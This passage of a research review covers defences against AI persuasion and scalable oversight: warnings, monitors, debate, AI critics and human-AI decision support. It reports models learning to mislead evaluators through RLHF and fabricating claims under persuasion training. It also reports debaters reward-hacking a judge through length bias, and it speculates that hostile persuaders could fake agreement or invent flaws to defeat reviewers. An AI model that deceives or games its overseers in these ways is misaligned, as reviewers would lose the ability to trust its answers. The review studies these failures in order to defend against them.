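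In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against each person's initial view, or in a random direction if the person was near the middle of the scale. Across both experiments, the warning reduced attitude change by 48%, with a 95% interval from 37% to 60%. The reduction was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because the AI didn't move people very far even without the warning. Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the AI would argue for, and this made no detectable difference.

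Half may be an underestimate of the warning's effect. When people start with a strong opinion, their second answer tends to drift toward the middle even if nobody argues with them. Some of the change in the unwarned group was probably this drift, which a warning can't prevent.

If a paragraph of text can halve persuasion, the first notice in DISARM might account for much of its 78%, with the tags adding less. That notice was also a general warning that the chatbot could be manipulative, and participants got it together with the tags, the explanations and the summary. The experiments are too different for a direct comparison, but the false alarms in AI Watchdog are also weak evidence that warnings work mostly by reminding people to be careful, in which case their accuracy may matter less than it seems.

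That would make monitors easier to build, but they would put people off good advice as well as bad. Orchinik and Rand didn't test this. They found that people's general trust in generative AI hardly changed, which suggests the warning was fairly targeted. But someone can trust AI in general and still dismiss a correct argument from the AI they were warned about. Political questions tend to have reasonable arguments on both sides, so the experiments can't show whether people resisted weak arguments more than strong ones.

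By the earlier estimate from Liu and colleagues' quiz experiment, listening to Claude does more good than harm only if it argues for the truth on more than about 55% of questions. If a warning halved the effect of true and false arguments alike, it would raise accuracy by 7.6 points when the AI always argued for the wrong answer, but lower it by 4.7 points when the AI told the truth 90% of the time. Such a warning therefore helps overall only if the AI misleads people on nearly half of the questions or more, or if the few questions on which it misleads them matter much more than the rest. The second condition could easily hold in oversight, because rejecting some good code wastes a reviewer's time, while approving a back door may lose the bank's money.

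*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, longer intervention, LLMimic. People spend about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate example answers and then choose which of two answers would earn the higher reward. They also write persuasive messages and see how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI.

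Each of the 274 participants then met one of three persuaders. One asked for donations to a charity, one tried to get money out of them for no stated purpose, and one was a booking assistant that promoted certain hotels. No real money changed hands. Trained participants had 42% lower odds of giving in, so if half of untrained people would give in, about 37% of trained people would. The result only just reached statistical significance, with a 95% interval from 4% to 65% lower odds.

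The training reduced giving in all three scenarios, including the one with a real charity, although each group was too small to establish the effect separately. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the training seems to make people resist persuasion in general, whether it is manipulative or legitimate. But they see some signs that trained participants could tell the difference. Among people who paid, those with training gave more to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the persuader with no cause ($43 against $61). Trained participants also rated the hotel assistant as more truthful than untrained participants did.

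Fan and colleagues classed the hotel scenario as ethical, but they also found that 23% of the assistant's sentences used biased information and 15% used scarcity, as when a seller warns that few rooms remain. If trained people rated this assistant as more truthful, the training may have taught them to watch for obvious requests for money but made them less wary of a slanted list of options, which an overseer is more likely to meet.

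The training did raise people's scores on an AI literacy questionnaire, but the scores didn't predict who gave in. So an organisation shouldn't assume that reviewers who pass a test on how AI works are harder to manipulate.

### Labels and a second AI

Labelling a message as AI-generated is even simpler, but it does little to reduce the message's persuasive effect. Fan and colleagues cite experiments by Gallegos and colleagues (2025) and Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) in which messages remained persuasive despite labels saying they were AI-generated or might be biased. This fits Tomaino's finding that people who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less. A label about a message's origin gives the reader no reason to think the message is wrong. A warning that the AI is trying to change the reader's mind is more relevant and seems to work better, at least in politics.

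Another possibility is to add a second AI that openly resists the persuader. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had an AI spend five turns trying to persuade each of 480 people in Japan to eat more healthily. Some participants talked with the persuader alone. Others were joined by a second AI called Yuu, which was presented as another participant to be persuaded. Yuu began by expressing doubts and asking questions. In some groups it was persuaded on the third turn, and in one group it never was.

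When the companion, Yuu, held out against the persuader, people's attitudes changed less than when they were alone with the persuader, by about 0.36 points on a five-point scale. When Yuu gave in, people's acceptance of the advice rose sharply at the same turn, but overall their attitudes didn't change significantly more than those of people with no companion. The group whose companion held out had also chatted with it about everyday habits beforehand. People alone with the persuader had no such chat, which may explain part of the difference between the two groups.

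Yuu's resistance made people less receptive to sound advice about eating regular, balanced meals. They seem to have responded to the companion's attitude as well as to anything it said. If so, a persuader can exploit the effect by adding an accomplice that pretends to be won over. Sasaki and Inaba present such a companion as a way to make persuasion more effective, and they found that friendly small talk beforehand made it work better.

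Poonsiriwong and colleagues worry that whoever controls a monitor like theirs could also use it to steer people, because it changed people's choices without making them more aware of manipulation. They recommend independent audits and argue that monitors should run on the user's own device, because a company that reads everyone's conversations could work out who is easiest to persuade.

### Whether help from AI builds lasting skill

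An overseer who works with an aid for long enough might learn to manage without it. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, tested this over four weeks with 67 people. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They discussed them with an AI that argued for the correct answer, then judged new items alone.

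People were about 21 percentage points more accurate with the AI's help, but the improvement didn't carry over to new items. Their accuracy right after using the AI was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they mistook more fake items for real ones. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, also fell, by 6.8 points over the month, but this could be chance.

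Participants showed no sign of learning to spot fakes, but the study doesn't show that the AI made them worse. Everyone used the AI, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of judging news items for a month. Tiredness could explain why the drop was larger at the end of a session than at the beginning. In the fact-checking experiments described earlier, people's unaided accuracy rose with practice. The 21-point gain is also a best case, because Rani and colleagues had tested the AI on 55 items and removed the six it got wrong. Participants therefore worked with an aid that was never mistaken, which an overseer can't count on.

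How the AI helps may matter. People whose AI asked guiding questions tended to be more accurate before getting help (a correlation of 0.46), and those whose AI gave the answer at the start tended to be less accurate (−0.31). The researchers looked at many conversational habits, so a few correlations of this size could arise by chance. If the pattern is real, designers of aids for overseers face a trade-off, since reviewers on a tight deadline will want the answer right away.

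### Comparing the designs

| Defence | Source of warnings | Persuader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISARM | The persuader's own plan | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with a hidden aim | Belief shift fell from 15.3 to 3.3 points |
| AI Watchdog, dismissible warning | A classifier that matched the script about 80% of the time | GPT-4o with scripted manipulation | Compliance fell from 71.7% to 53.7% |
| Warning and "Sponsored" labels | The seller's own list | Five leading models | Sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, possibly by chance |
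| Warning paragraph | The same text for everyone | GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.5 | Attitude change fell by about half |
| LLMimic training | None | GPT-4o | Odds of giving in fell by 42% |

The only monitor that knew the persuader's plan got the best result, but it's unclear how much knowing the plan contributed. The labels on sponsored books were just as accurate as DISARM's tags and achieved little, while a paragraph of text, with no detection, halved persuasion. The kind of decision people faced may explain more of the variation than the quality of the detector. People lose nothing by resisting a chatbot that pushes a belief they don't hold, but they have little reason to resist a recommendation for a book that might be good.

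None of these persuaders was trying to get past a monitor. The book-selling chatbot came closest, but it hid its intent from the customer. DISARM's opponent was a small, cheap model, and AI Watchdog's was already old by 2026. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between their five models, but all five were leading models of about the same age. No trial tested the same defence against both a weak persuader and a much stronger one. The trials therefore show that warnings can help people at a given moment, but they don't test whether that help keeps pace with stronger persuaders.

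The outcomes in these trials are also quite different from an overseer's verdict. Apart from the Paris hotels, the persuaders mostly promoted opinions, purchases and donations with no settled right answer. If a reviewer has to reach a correct verdict while an AI persuader makes dozens of claims in fifteen minutes, they need to know which claims are false as well as which sentences are pushy. An opposing debater has a reason to point out the false claims.

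## Trials of AI debate and criticism as help for human judges

An opposing debater helps an overseer only if the overseer can tell which debater is right. Researchers test whether overseers can do this by using questions with known answers.

1. The researchers choose a question with two possible answers, one right and one wrong.
2. They find a judge who can't easily answer it, either by hiding the source text or by choosing an unfamiliar subject.
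3. The judge either follows a debate between two AIs over a fixed number of rounds or takes part in a consultancy, the usual comparison, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The researchers assign this AI the right answer half of the time.
4. The judge picks an answer, and the researchers compare accuracy after debate, after consultancy and without help.

A judge in consultancy is like an overseer facing an AI persuader alone. Consultancy is also a harsh comparison, because a judge who always believed the consultant would score only 50%.

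### Early trials with hidden texts

The early trials used questions about long passages that the debaters could read but the judge couldn't. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns didn't make human judges more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported more success with longer debates between skilled human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* attributes many of the errors in consultancy to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. Debates between copies of GPT-4 did not show the same benefit.

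Khan and colleagues (2024) optimised AI debaters to be persuasive. Human judges of these debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for judges without help, according to the Longterm Wiki. Quanta Magazine reported that AI judges scored 76% with debate and 54% without it.

In these trials a debater could win by quoting a passage the judge had never seen, so some of the benefit probably came from finding evidence. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reports tests of debate with AI judges on a wider range of tasks. When the judges had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than having the judges answer alone. This result is more worrying for oversight because an overseer reviewing code can usually see all of it.

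### Judges with beliefs of their own

Michael and colleagues' judges began with no strong opinion, which is unusual for an overseer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones, before and after three rounds with GPT-4o. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With consultancy, it barely changed, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

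Rahman and colleagues emphasise that people with mainstream views had a final accuracy 15.2 points higher under debate than under consultancy. Debate itself raised accuracy by about 7 points among both these people and sceptics, while consultancy lowered it by more than 7 points among people with mainstream views. When a consultant argued against their correct answers, people with mainstream views kept them only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics.

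Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report a larger project from October 2026, with 507 participants in five conditions. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten subjects in science and technology that most people know little about. In a pair on American policy toward supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, the true statement was that the government banned the flights, which constrained an existing market, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then gave up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn.

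To control for prior beliefs, the researchers first asked participants about the subject in general, for example whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They kept the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs roughly equal, sometimes by randomly dropping responses from the larger group. Each participant then chose between the two specific statements, read one debate and chose again. The table compares the 92 people who read a debate with the 80 who questioned a consultant instead. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

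| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right afterwards | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Wrong at first, then switched to the right answer | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Right at first, then switched to the wrong answer | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58% to 68% | 57% to 73% |

The 16.3-point increase after debate is statistically significant, but the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the improvement might have come from answering a second time. The switching rates are better evidence because they account for the low starting point. After a debate, 35% of the people who were initially wrong switched answers, compared with 11% of those who were initially right. After a consultancy, both rates were a little over 40%.

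Debate therefore corrected mistakes no more often than a consultant did, but people who started with the right answer mostly kept it. Rahman and colleagues found much the same. Among people with mainstream views, 22.9% of consultancies turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 8.6% of debates. Protecting right answers may help an overseer facing a persuader more than correcting mistakes does, because the persuader often aims to talk the overseer out of a correct doubt.

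The 16.3-point gain probably overstates what a debate usually achieves. In two other conditions, participants read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one condition and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Pooling all 324 participants gives a gain of about 10 points, which would put final accuracy at about 59%, much lower than a bank would want from its code reviewers.

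### Discussion, voting and transfer

In one of those two conditions, small groups of people discussed the debate in a chat room. In the other, a hybrid procedure, each person joined a chat room with two AI models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had an invented personality and argued for one of the two statements. Everyone wrote up to 50 words in each of three turns, and the researchers didn't tell participants who else was in the chat. Accuracy in the hybrid groups rose from 54.3% after the debate to 57.1% after the chat, but a change that small could be chance. In the human groups it fell from 63.0% to 62.2%.

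Combining judges' votes appeared to work better. Carro and colleagues sorted judges of the same debate into groups of three and gave more weight to confident votes. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. This was a reanalysis of answers they had already collected, but it suggests that several overseers should record their verdicts separately before discussing them.

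The fifth condition tested whether reading a debate on one question improved people's judgement on a different question about the same subject. For example, someone who had read about the 1970s flight ban might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. The 89 participants were 50.6% accurate on the first question, before the debate, and 58.4% accurate on the second, after it.

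Carro and colleagues say the benefit appears to transfer, but the evidence is very weak. The 95% interval for the second figure runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing. They also note that accuracy was almost the same as when people answered the question under debate. The interval for that difference runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, too wide to show the two are equal. People whose general belief was already right did slightly worse on the second question than on the first.

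The results for AI judges were mixed, and less bleak than the paper's title suggests. When the researchers planted no belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, possibly by chance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Yet Claude Sonnet 4 without a debate was far more accurate than people with one, so leaving the decision to an AI worked better here than keeping an assisted human in it. The models had probably seen the relevant facts in training, an advantage they wouldn't have when judging a new piece of code.

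### Critics for people who review code

An AI aid can also criticise an answer without arguing for a different one. McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained AI critics to comment on code written by other models. The critics caught more bugs than unaided people did. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the AI's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, according to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026). The critics also invented bugs. People working with a critic invented fewer than the critic did alone but caught only about as many real ones, so the people mostly helped by filtering out false alarms.

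That filtering takes time and is hard to do well. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) collects comments from scientists who assessed AI reviews of published papers. Several were impressed that the AI had read the underlying code, which human reviewers rarely do, and one checked the code and confirmed that test data had leaked into training. Another thought the AI was probably right that a check was missing but, not having read all the code, could not "be certain that this check was not done elsewhere". A reviewer can quickly look at a line that a critic says is faulty, but may have to read all the code to confirm that something is missing.

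*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analyses 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents, a much lower rate than for suggestions from people. The AI suggestions they adopted added more length and complexity to the code than those from people. A rejected suggestion isn't necessarily wrong, and reviewers who get used to dismissing most AI suggestions may also dismiss important ones.

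Critics seem to improve along with the models they criticise. Saunders and colleagues (2022, cited by Elasky and colleagues) found that larger models were better critics, but that their own answers were harder to criticise. Whether people with a critic keep pace depends on which grows faster, the critic's skill or the difficulty of criticising the answers, and none of the code review studies measured that.

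### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

Answers can become harder to criticise without anyone intending it. Developers often train models by rewarding answers that people approve of, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues tested this method with evaluators who had only a few minutes to check each answer. Evaluators approved more of the model's answers after it was trained, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks.

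Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness, for instance by rewarding a model only if its program passed every test. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading questions, people often marked themselves as unsure because the model hadn't been rewarded for explaining its answers well. An overseer who judges answers by how convincing their explanations are may therefore prefer a model trained for human approval to one trained for correctness.

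Later work has found similar effects. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), this kind of training increased the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded models only for changing a simulated listener's beliefs. In one set of tests against stubborn listeners, the models went from making up about one claim per conversation to more than six after 100 training steps. They lied more often when trained against stubborn listeners than against neutral ones. If real people have the same effect, training models on the verdicts of an organisation's most sceptical reviewers could teach the models to fabricate claims.

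### Debate as a source of training labels

A critic might prevent this by exposing the false claims before the judge gives the reward. So far, the evidence comes from experiments in which the judge was also an AI.

Elasky and colleagues studied the quality of the judge's verdicts but not the training itself. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five combinations of models, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, and they didn't reject noticeably more of the right ones. More rounds of argument brought no further improvement.

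In the other two combinations, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, the judge checked solutions much less often after hearing from the critic. It seems to have relied on the critic's opinion instead. One commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an online account of the same work, objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't an adversary, and the researchers accepted this. The results are therefore better evidence about honest second opinions than about a contest with a persuader.

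Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, then trained the debaters. Alice solves a mathematics problem and Bob, the same model in a different role, criticises her solution. A weaker model votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct. Alice's reward is r, the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r.

Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and Alice's accuracy held up over many more steps. Her best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded only correct answers. Bob therefore closed

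(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The gain of two points is small, but stability matters more where nobody knows the right answers, because developers then can't tell when to stop training.

Bob also learned to fool the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the judge was biased toward length, so Bob's critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem, whether or not Alice was right. A limit of up to 150 words solved this, though it sometimes kept Bob from explaining his critiques properly. People are also more easily persuaded by an AI with no length limit, so trials with human judges would probably need one too.

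### Letting the AIs resolve their disagreement

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, suggest that the AIs shouldn't compete. Their method, again tested only with AI judges, starts with two strong models that give different answers to a hard question. In each turn, both models look for the particular premise or step on which they differ, and then each either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model gives the verdict.

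On 620 questions where exactly one of the two models was right at first, the judges were 62.1% accurate with this method and 49.2% accurate with debate. They were 57.0% accurate when they read each model's independent case and 19.6% accurate with no help. But the better model in each pair was right on 64.6% of these questions on its own, so a judge who always followed it would have done slightly better than with any of the methods.

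The judge also rarely had a disagreement to settle. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted their shared answer at least 99.5% of the time. Most of the errors were what Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps, in which the model that started out right adopts the wrong answer. GPT-4o was especially easy to sway, and 36% of its changes of answer were from right to wrong.

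Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are trying to find the truth. An AI persuader could pretend to look for a crux while talking the honest model out of its answer, and the overseer would then see two AIs agreeing. The method could still help when models make honest mistakes. When one of the models might be a persuader, the overseer is probably better off seeing the disagreement.

### How confirmation bias limits both kinds of help

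Debate and criticism both give the judge reasons to change their mind, and people tend to discount reasons that go against what they already believe. In Rahman and colleagues' trial, debate corrected 62% of the wrong answers people held with low confidence, but only 33% of those they held with high confidence. In Carro and colleagues' trial, accuracy among people with a false belief about the general subject rose from 20.0% to 44.4% after a debate, so most were still wrong.

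Overseers may also start out believing that the AI is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies designed around this belief. In the first, 192 people answered four questions each, on subjects such as contract law and the invented language Lojban. They could question an AI and knew it was usually but not always correct. Its initial answers were right on three of the four questions. Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers.

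People who had read both sides were 73% accurate, compared with 69% for those who had not and 75% for the AI alone. Reading both sides gave no clear overall benefit, but it made people more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, because the AI influenced them less. A person who began undecided would typically have become 83% confident in the AI's answer without the opposing arguments and 74% confident with them.

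Some participants overcame a wrong initial answer by catching the AI in a contradiction, and in 20 of the 72 such cases the AI argued for the right answer during the conversation. A consistent AI persuader would give participants fewer chances to do this.

In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. They saw GPT-4's answer first, which was right 75% of the time, and GPT-4 also gave half of them a list of things to look up. Those with the list were 73% accurate and those without it 74%, so neither group did better than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer.

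People in both groups also became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. They knew the AI's answer before they began searching, which may have influenced what they looked for and how they interpreted what they found. The list of things to look up had the same weakness because it was based on the answer under review. The bank could test having reviewers write down their own view of a change before they read the coding agent's case for it.

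Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with an AI did better than either people or the AI alone. They found that on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the AI were less likely to be right. The simplest explanation was that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the AI. This works as long as people know things the AI doesn't, which becomes less common as models improve.

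### When a second side helps

Debate looks good partly because the comparison is with a consultant who is wrong half of the time. In Rahman and colleagues' trial, judges ended up right in about 84% of consultancies when the consultant argued for the truth and in 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If a consultant argues for the truth on a share s of questions, and judges respond to it in the same way, then

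accuracy = 84s + 37(1 − s).

This equals the 70% that judges reached with debate when s is about 0.70. A single adviser who is right more often than that would help judges more than a debate, because a debate always gives the wrong answer an advocate. The threshold is rough, since people might trust a reliable adviser more. But it suggests saving debate for cases where the adviser may have a reason to mislead, or where accepting a falsehood would do far more harm than rejecting a truth.

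Evidence is mixed on how much harm the extra advocate does. Recchia and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy on questions where the AI was right. In the 2024 tests with AI judges, adding an opponent lowered accuracy when the first AI was right but helped when the first AI was wrong.

The opponent also needs to offer something the judge can check. In the debate on supersonic flight, the honest debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, and someone who remembers Concorde can settle the debate from that fact alone. A judge who can't check either side's claims has to go by how the arguments sound, which a persuader can exploit. A hostile AI acting as a critic of the bank's code could likewise invent a plausible flaw in every good change until the reviewers either stopped releasing software or stopped listening to critics.

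In the trials by Carro and by Rahman, both debaters were copies of the same model, so the results don't show how people judge when the honest debater is the weaker one.

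## Studies of decision support in medicine and other work

Researchers have studied people working with AI in clinics and offices far more often than people facing an AI persuader. The largest synthesis, an automated review by Vaccaro and colleagues, combined 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI in its October 2026 run. People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.53 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.61). But in the 171 comparisons where the AI was also tested alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two, with a g of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). In the earlier example, reviewers judged 20 code changes and their scores had a standard deviation of 4. For them, a g of 0.53 would mean about two more correct verdicts than an unaided reviewer, and a g of −0.35 would mean about 1.4 fewer than the reviewer or the aid alone, whichever was better.

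### How the automated review works

AI agents do almost all of the work, following a plan that the researchers registered in advance.

1. The researchers searched two databases and twelve earlier reviews, which gave them 1,759 records to start from.
2. An agent follows the citations to and from every paper that qualifies. By October this had produced 15,495 records.
3. A second agent read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 papers.
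4. A third read the full texts, kept 420 and extracted the averages, standard deviations and group sizes.
5. A statistical model pools the results, allowing for the fact that one experiment often supplies several of them.

The cycle repeats on a schedule, so the estimates change as new papers appear.

Vaccaro and colleagues checked the agents, which run on OpenAI models, by having an Anthropic model redo a random 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the agents' decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full texts, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or group sizes. Even with no errors in 30 papers, the true share of papers with an error could be almost 10%. The researchers also checked 30 papers per stage themselves, and they acknowledge that models from different families may make similar mistakes.

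More than 90% of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular job. The averages also combine measures of speed, accuracy and creative quality. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which may mean that some small studies with disappointing results were never published. The loss against the better party comes from only 54 experiments, and it shrank to −0.20 when the researchers left out eight unusual ones. Part of the loss may also be an artefact, because the higher of two averages is usually inflated a little by chance, which makes the "better" party look slightly better than it is.

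### When the AI is the stronger partner

Vaccaro and colleagues found much the same pattern in their 2024 review of 106 experiments, almost none of which are in the later review.

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Team compared with the human alone | 0.64 (370 effect sizes) | 0.53 (1,955 effect sizes) |
| Team compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (370 effect sizes) | −0.35 (171 effect sizes) |

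The intervals around −0.23 and −0.35 overlap, so there is no clear sign that the loss has grown or shrunk with newer AI.

The 2024 average combines two opposite results. Human-AI teams outperformed both the human and the AI working alone when the human was better at the task (g = 0.46), but they did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of these systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

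A simpler explanation would produce the same pattern. People who get advice and keep the final say usually do somewhat better than they did alone. Any improvement counts as synergy if they started ahead of the AI, but if they started behind, they have to close the gap first. The figures fit this explanation, since people gained more over their unaided performance when the AI was stronger than they were (0.74) than when it was weaker (0.46), but not enough to catch up with the stronger AI.

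The 2026 review discusses this split only for augmentation. Teams beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the human was. When the human is stronger, beating the human alone is the same as synergy, so this result raises some doubt about whether the 0.46 still holds for generative AI. The case where the AI is stronger matters more for overseers, since developers keep improving the aids.

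### How a team falls short of its AI

The hotel-review experiment mentioned earlier, where people scored 55%, the team 69% and the AI 73%, shows how a team can do worse than the AI alone. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, had about 25 people in each group judge whether 30 reviews were genuine. The "AI" was a set of prepared answers, which were right on 19 of 20 ordinary reviews but on only two of five very short ones and one of five with more than three exclamation marks. The researchers told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, although it was right on only 22 of the 30 reviews.

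One group saw only the AI's answers and did not do significantly better than people working alone. A second group also saw a note beside each short or exclamatory review giving the AI's accuracy on that type. The 69% appears to be the second group's score, because the interval for its lead over unaided people, 6 to 22 points, centres on 14.

The notes made a much better score possible. If an AI is right only 20% of the time on a two-choice question, the sensible response is to choose the opposite. Someone who accepted the AI's answers on the ordinary reviews and reversed them on the other ten would have got

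19 + 3 + 4 = 26 out of 30, or 87%.

But the notes didn't measurably improve people's accuracy on those ten reviews. Most of the group's gain came from following the AI on the ordinary reviews.

The notes were more helpful to people identifying birds. Participants who saw only the AI's answers were worse at telling two kinds of woodpecker apart than people with no AI. Those who were also told that the AI confused the two did as well as people with no AI. Presumably they could see the difference once they knew to look, whereas people asked to spot fake reviews had little skill of their own to rely on. In the payment-software example, a warning that the monitor often misses a certain kind of bug would help only if the reviewer could find that kind of bug without the monitor.

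### Following wrong advice

Experts over-rely on AI too. In a 2023 study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Approximate overall accuracy |
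|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column averages the other two, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time, and only the very experienced radiologists did about as well.

The radiologists in the study never read the scans without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging reported. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions might have been harder than the rest, in which case the suggestions don't explain the whole drop.

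Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, fill that gap with a smaller study of a real commercial system. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and read them again six weeks later with it. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The typical reader caught 71% of these cancers without AI and 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that readers' eyes also settled on slightly fewer points per second in these cases when they used AI. Everyone did the unaided reading first, but practice should have raised the second score, not lowered it.

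False alarms did not do the same damage. On 14 healthy scans that the AI had marked as suspicious, readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the researchers' view that readers may dismiss false alarms, so makers of these systems should concentrate on reducing misses. A mark gives readers something to examine, but when the AI marks nothing, they seem to take that as reassurance. A monitor that flags nothing in a coding agent's change could have the same effect on a reviewer.

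Experience sometimes protects people from false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63% of scans as normal without the AI but only 23% when it raised false alarms. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal in both cases. Teaching people about AI may protect them less. Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a trial in which wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy.

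A better aid can also make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters judged résumés with AI help. Those with a high-quality AI read the résumés less carefully and performed worse than those with a deliberately imperfect one. If code reviewers respond the same way, their reduced care will offset some of the benefit of improving a monitor.

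### Ignoring right advice

The best-known case of people failing to benefit from a capable AI is a late-2023 trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients, and half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual references. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then chose one and proposed the next steps. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the whole answer.

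The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the interval for the difference ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better. GPT-4 alone scored 92% across three runs of the same cases.

This looks like under-reliance, but the physicians may never have received good advice to reject. The researchers had refined the prompt they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone, while more than half of the physicians used the chatbot less than once a month or had hardly tried it. The researchers suggest training physicians to write prompts or building good prompts into the software. An overseer's aid that reports its findings without being prompted, as the monitor did with the untested function, avoids this problem. The cases were also tidy summaries written by clinicians, so the 92% doesn't show that GPT-4 could have managed the patients by itself.

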